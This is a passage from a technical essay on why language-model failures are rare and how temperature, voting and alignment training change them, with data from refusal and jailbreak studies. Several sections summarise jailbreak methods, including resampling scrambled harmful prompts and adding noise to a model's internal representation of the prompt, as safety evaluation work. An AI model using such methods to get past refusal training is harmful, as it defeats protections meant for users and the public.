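Here p(x, r) is the share of answers that fail when both the prompt and the trace are fixed. If half the traces always lead to a harmful answer and the other half never do, p(x) is 0.5, while p(x, r) is either 0 or 1. All the variation in the answers therefore comes from sampling if the input is the prompt alone, and from the input if it also includes the trace.

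Some real prompts come close to this. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Fixing the trace substantially reduced the spread of scores in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

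A single sentence of reasoning could be enough to change the outcome. For one prompt about identity theft, the researchers gave a small model the first sentence of its reasoning and sampled 15 continuations. The average score was 0.98 when that sentence began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0 when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The researchers chose this prompt from those on which the reasoning trace mattered most, and GPT-OSS-20B usually settled on an outcome more gradually.

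On many other prompts, the trace makes little difference. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four models at the first token of their reasoning. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76 to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they fixed the first fifth of a trace, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. This is consistent with Yamaguchi and colleagues' result, because the classifier can succeed by telling clear-cut prompts apart, even if the trace decides the outcome on borderline ones.

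The boundary can go anywhere in the output. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures what part of a trace does by keeping that part and resampling only the text that follows. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) repeats this at several points to track how the likely answers change as the model reasons. In the bleach question, the model fails if its first token is "Yes", and p(x) is 0.01 when the boundary is before that token. If the boundary moves to just after the token, 99 in 100 inputs never lead to failure and the other one always does.

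### Is the distinction arbitrary?

Any rare failure can be classed as either kind, depending on what counts as the input. If the input includes the exact text, the batch, the chip and the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, then it determines the output, and every rare failure is rare in input space. If the input is just "a query to this model", then there is only one input, and every rare failure is rare in sampling space. A critic could reasonably say that the two kinds of rarity reflect how somebody chose to define the input, and not anything about the model.

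Researchers can classify a failure as rare in input space or in sampling space only after they state what stays fixed between repeats and what may vary. Anyone can then measure p(x) and the within-prompt correlation, which predict what happens when someone repeats whatever is fixed. Similarly, the share of variation in height that lies between families depends on whether cousins count as family, but researchers can measure it once they settle that. Messing's method comes from psychometrics, where researchers have long separated the effects of test questions from those of the people marking the answers. He treats wordings as versions of one item only if they measure the same thing, and for agents he counts different system instructions and tools as different wordings.

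The objection applies more strongly to comparisons between studies. Broadwater counts slightly altered copies of a prompt as repeats of it, while Kadadekar treats even a change of batch as a different condition. The same failure could therefore count as rare in sampling space in one study and rare in input space in the other.

Treating different wordings of a request as the same prompt also requires an assumption about how often people use each wording, because the request's failure probability, unlike that of an exact prompt, depends on those frequencies. Even a failure that is equally likely on every request could therefore become more common if users changed their wording. Grok-3's 25 equally weighted paraphrases are not a sample of how people write.

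For a user, it is natural to count two prompts as the same when the typed message is the same, because the message is all the user can hold fixed. Pressing "retry" draws a new sample, probably under different server conditions, but usually leaves the developer's instructions and the stored memory in place. If the bad answer comes back, rewording the question or starting a new chat without memory changes more of the input.

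To measure the effect of sampling, a tester has to repeat the whole prompt, including any hidden text, with the same model version and server settings. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch settings the deployed system will use. The tester can then vary the wording to measure its effect separately. For survey questions, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses 10 repeats of one wording to measure the effect of sampling and 30 wordings at temperature 0 to measure the effect of wording.

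To reproduce a complaint, a developer should resend the whole logged prompt, because the typed message alone may have a very different p(x). To repair the failure, the developer should target the request as a whole and test the new model on many wordings of it. If Phi-4's developers trained it to refuse the "belittle" question and then tested only that question, they could see no failures in thousands of outputs even though other paraphrases still produced them.

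## Why sharpening removes rare bad samples but leaves failing prompts failing

A developer who wants fewer failures without retraining the model can lower the temperature. This sharpens the output distribution on every prompt, moving probability towards the outputs that were already most likely. It makes failures much rarer on prompts that seldom fail, but tends to remove the occasional good answer on prompts that usually fail.

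### How temperature changes the odds

Take a prompt with only two possible outputs, one safe and one a failure. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), so a p(x) of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T, and the rescaling that follows cancels out of the odds:

new odds of failure = (old odds of failure)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, so p(x) falls from 0.1 to 0.012. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so p(x) rises from 0.9 to 0.988.

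| p(x) at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00015 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9998 | 1 |

The turning point is a p(x) of one half, where the odds are 1 and stay 1 when raised to any power. When p(x) is far below one half, the new p(x) is close to the old one raised to the power 1/T, and when it is far above, the probability of a good answer shrinks at the same rate. Someone retrying a prompt with a p(x) of 0.9 needs ten attempts on average to get a good answer at T = 1, and 82 at T = 0.5.

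A temperature of 0.5 therefore cuts the failure rate in case B from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, but it doesn't change the rate in case A, where p(x) is always 0 or 1.

### A population with both kinds of failure

Now suppose that 99% of prompts have a p(x) of 0.01 and the other 1% have a p(x) of 0.9.

| Temperature | p(x) on ordinary prompts | p(x) on failing prompts | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from failing prompts |
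|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.988 | 1.00% | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00% | 100% |

The overall failure rate almost halves, but lowering the temperature further cannot reduce it. At temperature 0, the failure rate is the share of queries whose p(x) was above one half.

As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, the within-prompt correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.98. The failures users report therefore become easier to reproduce, but retrying a failing prompt almost never works any more.

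Sharpening can also raise the overall failure rate. If 90% of prompts have a p(x) of 0.01 and 10% have a p(x) of 0.7, a temperature of 0.5 raises the rate from 7.9% to 8.5%.

### Majority voting

Another way to sharpen a model is to sample several answers to one prompt and return the most common. With two possible answers and three votes, the system fails when at least two votes are failures, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, where p = p(x). A p(x) of 0.1 falls to 0.028, while 0.6 rises to 0.65 and 0.9 to 0.97. With five votes, these become 0.009, 0.68 and 0.991, close to the values for T = 0.5. Five votes would lower the failure rate of the mixed population above from 1.89% to 0.99%.

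The turning point is again one half. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the equivalent result about juries in 1785: adding jurors helps if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise makes the verdict worse. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) applied the same mathematics to language models and found that on some tests GPT-3.5's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased, because extra votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

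This happens, for example, if 60% of prompts have a p(x) of 0.15 and 40% have a p(x) of 0.55. The failure rate is 31% with one sample and 25% with seven votes. By then voting has nearly eliminated failures on the easier prompts, but more votes continue to slowly raise the failure rate on the harder ones, so the overall rate climbs back to about 34% with 101 votes and approaches 40% as the number of votes grows.

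Average accuracy can also improve while most prompts get worse. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science exam. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a correct answer rose sharply on a few questions.

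These questions were very hard for such models. On *SafeLawBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety questions, voting raised the average score of 18 of 20 models, and the models that gained had average scores above 49%. One would expect this if the correct answer was already the most common one on most questions.

Ideally a developer would use voting only on the prompts where it helps, but those prompts are hard to find. Bahuguna tried using agreement between samples to find them. Even on the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

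### Training towards a reward

Alignment training can do something that temperature and voting cannot. In a common form, a reward model or an automatic check scores each output. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new output probabilities differ from the old ones. The best possible result has a known form:

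new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. For a prompt with two outputs, it gives:

new odds of failure = old odds of failure × exp(−gap/β)

The gap is the safe output's reward minus the failing output's reward. Sharpening raises the odds to a power, so odds above 1 stay above 1. A reward multiplies the odds, so a large enough gap can move them across 1. The next table uses a gap of 4.6β, which changes the odds by a factor of 100.

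| Change to the model | Prompt with p = 0.01 | Prompt with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| Sharpening to T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 98.8% |
| Reward favours the safe output | 0.01% | 8.3% |
| Reward favours the failure | 50% | 99.9% |

If the reward is right on every prompt, the failure rate of the mixed population falls from 1.89% to 0.09%. If it is right on the ordinary prompts but wrong on the failing ones, the rate falls only to 1.01%, about the same as with sharpening. A reward can also create failing prompts. If it is wrong on only 2% of the ordinary prompts, the model will fail on those about half the time, adding about one percentage point to the failure rate. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) allows for rewards so misleading that a model would do better by aiming for the opposite.

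*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, whatever the value of β. So if a reward model scores an invented court case as highly as a real one, weakening the KL penalty will not make the real one more likely relative to the invented one.

Even a correct reward may be too weak to fix a frequent failure. If the odds of failure start at 99 to 1 and the reward divides them by 10, the model still fails 91% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this dependence on the starting model as a bias in the method that can eliminate minority opinions when the starting odds are 99 to 1 against them.

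### Sharpening as a special kind of reward

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as tilting a model towards the outputs it is most certain about. In the paper's main example, the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that putting this reward into the formula raises every output's probability to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities, just as T = 0.5 does in the two-output case.

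The reward gap is then log((1 − p(x))/p(x)), which is positive when p(x) is below one half and negative when it is above. So pure sharpening amounts to training towards a reward that favours success on prompts that usually succeed and failure on prompts that usually fail.

Training experiments support this. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined models that learned from their own confidence or majority votes, without access to correct answers. Accuracy rose, then collapsed, and on each problem, training amplified the model's initial preference. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority-vote answers also improved and then deteriorated. Performance stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong majority answers, which is good evidence that those answers caused the decline.

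The formulas treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, training that reinforced an error on one problem could still correct the answer to another. So self-training can fix the model's answers to some failing prompts, though the formulas don't predict which ones.

Human preferences can mix sharpening with a genuine reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more likely more helpful. If this bias has strength a, the ideal result of training is:

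new odds of failure = (old odds of failure)^(1 + a/β) × exp(−true gap/β)

The true gap is the difference in quality without the bias. For a prompt with a p(x) of 0.9 and a β of 0.1, a true gap of 0.22 is enough to bring p(x) below one half if there is no bias. If a is 0.5, the gap must be 1.32, six times as large. Zhang and colleagues estimated a at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they used the log-probability per token, so these estimates do not translate directly into a power for whole outputs.

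Training a model on example responses does not always sharpen it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that this training can leave outputs less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

The claim that failing prompts keep failing therefore applies to pure sharpening, not to alignment training in general. A drop in output entropy, like the one Yang and colleagues measured after alignment, is not enough to tell whether the training was pure sharpening. In the table above, entropy on the failing prompt falls both when sharpening raises p(x) to 98.8% and when a good reward lowers p(x) to 8.3%.

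### When the likeliest output is safe but most outputs fail

The turning point of one half is exact only when there is one safe output and one failing output. Real prompts have a huge number of each. In the bleach example, the safe answers were split between two opening tokens, so at T = 0.5 the dangerous answer came up once in about 8,200 queries instead of the once in 9,802 that the two-output formula gives.

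The effect can be much larger. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.2, always starting with "Sorry". Eight other opening tokens have probability 0.1 each, and all lead to harmful answers. Then p(x) is 0.8, but greedy decoding chooses "Sorry", so the model refuses every time. The table also shows the reverse case, with eight safe openings and one harmful one.

| Temperature | p(x) with one safe opening and eight harmful ones | p(x) with eight safe openings and one harmful one |
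|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who ran the first prompt only at temperature 0 would call it safe, while four out of five users at temperature 1 would get a harmful answer. The tester could easily catch this by drawing ten samples at temperature 1, which would all be refusals only about once in 10 million tests.

In this example, failures become rarer because each harmful opening is less likely than the safe one, even though the harmful openings together are more likely. Tomihari and Sato prove a general version of this rule for tempering whole outputs, or raising the probability of each complete output to a power. As the power increases, the average of any score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that score and the log-probability of the outputs. A little more sharpening therefore reduces p(x) if failing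 outputs have a lower average log-probability than safe ones, regardless of the total probability of each group.

Voting also depends on how the outputs are grouped. In the first column of the table, "harmful" would beat "safe" by 80% to 20%. If each opening counted as a separate answer, the refusal would win with enough votes. Similarly, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that a correct answer that appears only 20% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are all different.

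Long outputs make such cases more plausible, because they contain many small choices. If an answer has ten steps, each with an independent 0.1 chance of a mistake that ruins it, the answer fails 65% of the time at T = 1. Because each mistake is rare, sharpening to T = 0.5 reduces its chance to 0.012 per step, and the answer then fails only 12% of the time.

Sharpening can also make a harmful answer more likely. Suppose the answer takes ten steps and the model has a 0.1 chance of stopping to refuse at each one. The model finishes the answer 35% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, because here the refusal is the rare event that sharpening removes.

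### Tempering tokens and tempering whole outputs

Temperature acts on one token at a time, while the formula for training on a model's own log-probabilities applies to whole outputs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. For each possible next token, temperature takes the combined probability of all the outputs that could follow and raises it to a power. Tempering whole outputs raises each output's probability to that power before adding them up, which favours tokens that lead to a few likely outputs over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

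*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which each output is two tokens long and each token is either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9, and after b, both tokens are equally likely. If outputs that start with b are failures, p(x) is 0.4.

| Output | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Whole outputs squared |
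|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| Total for failures | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.213 |

Temperature sampling gives the result the odds formula predicts, because the first token alone determines whether the output fails. Tempering whole outputs reduces failures further, because neither failing output is very likely by itself. Tomihari and Sato show that the difference between the two methods depends entirely on how spread out the possible continuations are after each token.

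The two methods can move p(x) in opposite directions. Suppose a harmful opening has probability 0.6 and leads to four equally likely answers, while a safe opening has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Temperature 0.5 raises p(x) from 0.6 to 0.69, but squaring the probabilities of whole outputs and renormalizing lowers it to 0.36. The most likely complete output is the safe one, with probability 0.4 against 0.15 for each harmful answer. Greedy decoding never produces it, because it selects the harmful opening first.

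Tempering whole outputs can also make a rare failure common. Suppose a user asks for a story, and the first token decides whether the model recites a memorised passage, with probability 0.01, or writes one of 990,000 equally likely original stories. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 reduces the chance of the memorised passage to about 1 in 10,000. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole outputs raises it to 99%, because each original story is much less likely than the memorised passage.

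Exact tempering of whole outputs is impractical for a real model because it requires a sum over every possible output. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing approximations do not achieve it with realistic amounts of computing. Those methods mostly search for likely outputs, and a simpler procedure that repeatedly keeps the most likely partial answers produced similar gains. The researchers then trained models to match the tempered distribution more closely. This gave better accuracy than ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the starting model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

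## What experiments show about temperature and alignment training

Under the formulas, lowering the temperature should remove rare failures on prompts that usually go well, but not fix prompts that usually fail. Experiments on real models broadly support this, though temperature seems to matter less than the odds formula implies. Alignment training does more than sharpen the output distribution, and it helps far more on some prompts than on others.

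### One greedy output against 10,000 samples

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of sharpening, so comparing it with ordinary sampling gives an idea of how many failures sharpening could remove. The 10,000-sample experiment by Angell and colleagues on 313 harmful requests allows this comparison for five models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
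|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B complied with five requests under greedy decoding and with about 230 at least once in 10,000 samples. For nearly all of those 230, the model could produce a harmful answer but did not when it always chose the most likely token. The middle column shows the failures that would remain if a developer set the temperature to 0. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, would still comply with one request in six.

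A request counts in the right-hand column if even one of its 10,000 outputs is harmful, so the column is not a failure rate. Someone who sends a request with only one harmful output in 10,000, and sends it once, is almost as unlikely to get a harmful answer at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. The experiment also changed the temperature and the number of outputs together, and it tested no temperatures between 0 and 1. It is good evidence that sharpening would help on most of the requests where these models can fail, but it doesn't show how quickly p(x) falls as the temperature drops.

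### Resampling attacks that had worked once

Testing the other half of the prediction requires prompts on which models often fail. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found such prompts by scrambling letters and switching capitals in a harmful request until some version drew a harmful answer. They then resent each successful version unchanged, 100 times at each of two temperatures. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

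| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The averages over the six models are 28.6% and 32.8%. (The caption in the paper gives 32% and 47%, which do not match its own figures.)

Individual prompts' failure rates changed a great deal with temperature, even though the average barely moved. Many prompts failed part of the time at temperature 1 but tended to fail either nearly always or almost never at temperature 0. The theory predicts this pattern, and the increases and decreases in failure rates can cancel in the average. If every Gemini 1.5 Pro prompt had failed 14.9% of the time in the same way, greedy decoding would have produced all failures or none. The average stayed at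 15%, so these prompts must have differed from one another, even though all of them had worked once.

The temperature 1 column also estimates how often a failure repeats, which for rare failures is close to the within-prompt correlation, ρ. If each scrambled version counts as a prompt, ρ is roughly 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and at most 0.46 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On every model in the table, the average scrambled version that got past the model's training once would do so again less than half the time. Its first success was therefore partly due to a lucky sample, even though such a request looks like a textbook case of a rare input.

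Lowering the temperature is a weak defence against an attacker who can keep changing the prompt. When Hughes and colleagues ran their prompt-scrambling attack at temperature 0, its success rate on text models dropped by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Scrambling the prompt still varies the responses when sampling no longer does. Sending the original requests 500 times at temperature 0, without scrambling them, helped the attacker very little.

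### The resistance that temperature does not change

Neither experiment measured what happens between temperatures 0 and 1. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran a similar attack at five temperatures on 100 harmful requests. Instead of scrambling letters, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and reused the same noise at every temperature. The results fit a formula from physics:

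p = exp(−α − η/T), with a maximum of 1

Both α and η measure resistance to the attack, but α depends only on the request, while η also depends on the noise. In a physical analogy, a ball must get over a hill and through a gap to reach the next valley. Heating the system gives the ball more energy to climb the hill, which represents η, but does not widen the gap, which represents α.

With α at zero, the formula raises p to the power 1/T, as the odds formula does for rare failures. That version overstated the effect of temperature, because failures were more common than it predicted at low temperatures and less common at high ones. Including α reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5 at the four temperatures Biroli had not used to fit the formula.

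The correction can be large. The average α for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 2.14. If a prompt with that α fails once in 100 samples at temperature 1, the odds formula predicts about one failure in 10,000 at temperature 0.5, while Biroli's formula predicts about one in 1,200.

Biroli's formula cannot hold down to temperature 0. In the formula, p never rises as the temperature falls, and with an α of 2.14, p cannot exceed 0.12 at any temperature. Yet some of the prompts that Hughes and colleagues resampled failed nearly every time under greedy decoding. The formula seems to describe prompts that seldom fail, and it lacks the turning point at one half.

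The judge's accuracy is another weakness. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of outputs, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same outputs. When people checked a sample from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. Biroli repeated the analyses of two Qwen models with the stricter judge, and the same kind of formula fitted with different constants. There is therefore better evidence that a part that does not depend on temperature exists than there is for its size.

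### Voting on easy mathematics

Majority voting sharpens a model's distribution over final answers rather than over tokens. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it on school mathematics that models almost always get right. They turned nine word problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers.

More votes helped much more on some problems than on others. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 4 votes to 16 cut the failure rate on a problem about sugar and water from 0.295% to 0.020%, almost 15-fold. On a problem about harvesting fruit, the rate fell only from 0.44% to 0.31%. This makes sense if most failures on the first problem came from versions that the model usually gets right, and most failures on the second came from versions that it usually gets wrong. Ties also explain part of the drop, because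 Kim and colleagues counted them as failures and they are more common with 4 votes than with 16.

The failures that survived voting were concentrated in certain versions of a problem. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On the sugar problem, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions with a ratio that ended in one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues conclude that failures are systematic rather than random.

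That conclusion is sound for answers chosen by vote, but voting itself removes most of the random failures. With fewer votes, the failures were less concentrated, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well on single outputs. They also left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because these produced no failures they could study.

The failing prompts in the sense of case A are particular combinations of 2/7 with other numbers, not all prompts that contain 2/7. The fraction is one of 31 in the template, and with 24 votes gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.034% of all versions, so it must have failed on only about 1% of the versions with 2/7. A developer who retrained the model on every 2/7 problem would use about a hundred versions that already work for each one that doesn't.

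### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much changes from one attempt to the next. They used a standard split from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

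This is closely related to the within-prompt correlation. If a failure scores 1 and a good answer scores 0, the average squared error on a prompt is p, which splits into a bias part, p², and a variance part, p(1 − p). The variance share across all prompts is then

E[p(1 − p)] / E[p] = 1 − E[p²] / E[p]

The last fraction is the chance that a failure repeats when someone sends the same prompt again. The variance share is therefore 0 in case A and 0.9999 in case B. For the scrambled prompts that Hughes and colleagues collected, the repeat rates imply a variance share between about 0.54 and 0.85.

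Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 outputs per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in long attempts, although their accuracy was similar.

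Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. These results fit reasonably well with the concentrated failures on easy mathematics. As a model gets better at a task, its scattered errors disappear first, so the few prompts it keeps failing account for more of the remaining errors.

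The researchers also averaged the answer probabilities from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini at each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Voting, by contrast, makes the wrong answer more certain on a prompt that usually fails. Neither method is much use once an agent has deleted a file, because the agent cannot go back and try again.

These results describe common errors, since a failure that happens once in 1,000 outputs will usually not appear in a sample of thirty. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance they report comes from differences in the input.

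### The same model before and after alignment

Unlike temperature and voting, training changes the model itself. To measure its effect, Biroli ran the noise attack on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A request's resistance is the negative logarithm of its failure probability, averaged over the noise. Instruction tuning raised the average resistance from 0.72 to 4.40 and its standard deviation across requests from 0.32 to 1.76. The table converts these figures back into probabilities.

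| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability on a typical request | 0.49 | 0.012 |
| Range that covers about two thirds of requests | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.07 |
| Within-prompt correlation implied by the fit | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Sharpening alone could not have produced this result. The base model's probabilities for these requests ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and a temperature of 0.5 would have widened that range to about 0.23 to 0.80. Training instead moved nearly all the probabilities far below one half, as a reward for refusing would.

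However, the reward cannot have worked equally well on every request. If training had divided all the odds of failure by the same number, the ratio between the odds at the two ends of the range would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose from about 4 in the base model to about 36 in the tuned model. Failures became much rarer, but they depended more on the request.

This comparison covers one pair of models, and Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each model, so part of the gap may come from the noise. Alignment does not always produce a wide spread. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B had spreads of 0.55 and 0.69, while Llama-3.1-8B had 1.89.

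### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Researchers have argued longest about this question in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Models are trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and is rewarded for correct ones. Results are usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of failing a problem on one attempt, pass@k is the average of 1 − p^k over all problems. For k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. For large k, it depends almost entirely on the problems where p is close to 1.

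Accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model fails each problem in one half of a test set with probability 0.7 and each problem in the other half with probability 0.99. Training changes these failure probabilities to 0.2 and 1. Accuracy rises from 15.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because the model no longer has rare successes on the harder half.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models in several model families. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. For a smaller model,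 training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 1 and the number with accuracy 0.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. Low entropy doesn't fully explain why the trained models fell behind. Raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

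This is odd if training follows the reward formula, because a correct reward should make correct answers more likely on every problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a gap between the formula and the usual training method. The method scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a failure probability p of 0.99, this happens 92% of the time. Training on other problems keeps changing the model and can eliminate its rare successes on this one.

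The same arithmetic limits how much such training can reduce failures that are rare in sampling space. If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 outputs, 99.92% of groups of eight contain only good answers, and those groups also provide no training signal. Any improvement has to come mostly from training on other prompts.

Two recent papers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. The pass@64 values match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so if the test had only 30 problems, the drop is a single problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models combine steps they can already do into solutions that the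 base model did not have.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the sharpening explanation. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to match this gain by tempering the base model's whole outputs, but found no consistent improvement on AIME. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, tempering added two to four points but still left the base models well behind the trained ones.

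That test alone is not conclusive, since the sampling method only approximates true tempering and often had problems with long answers. The share of AIME outputs with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain by itself. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's most likely token at the later points where the models differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

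At each point of disagreement, the trained model prefers a token that the base model ranks second or lower. Lowering the temperature can never move such a token into first place, so reinforcement learning must be doing something besides sharpening next-token choices. Even so, everything the trained model produces may be something the base model could already have produced, and much of the dispute depends on what "could" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve a problem with enough attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training multiplies the odds of success by 1,000. The chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 0.3% to about 92%. Researchers could reasonably describe that as either a new ability or an old one made more likely.

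### Repairing prompts that fail

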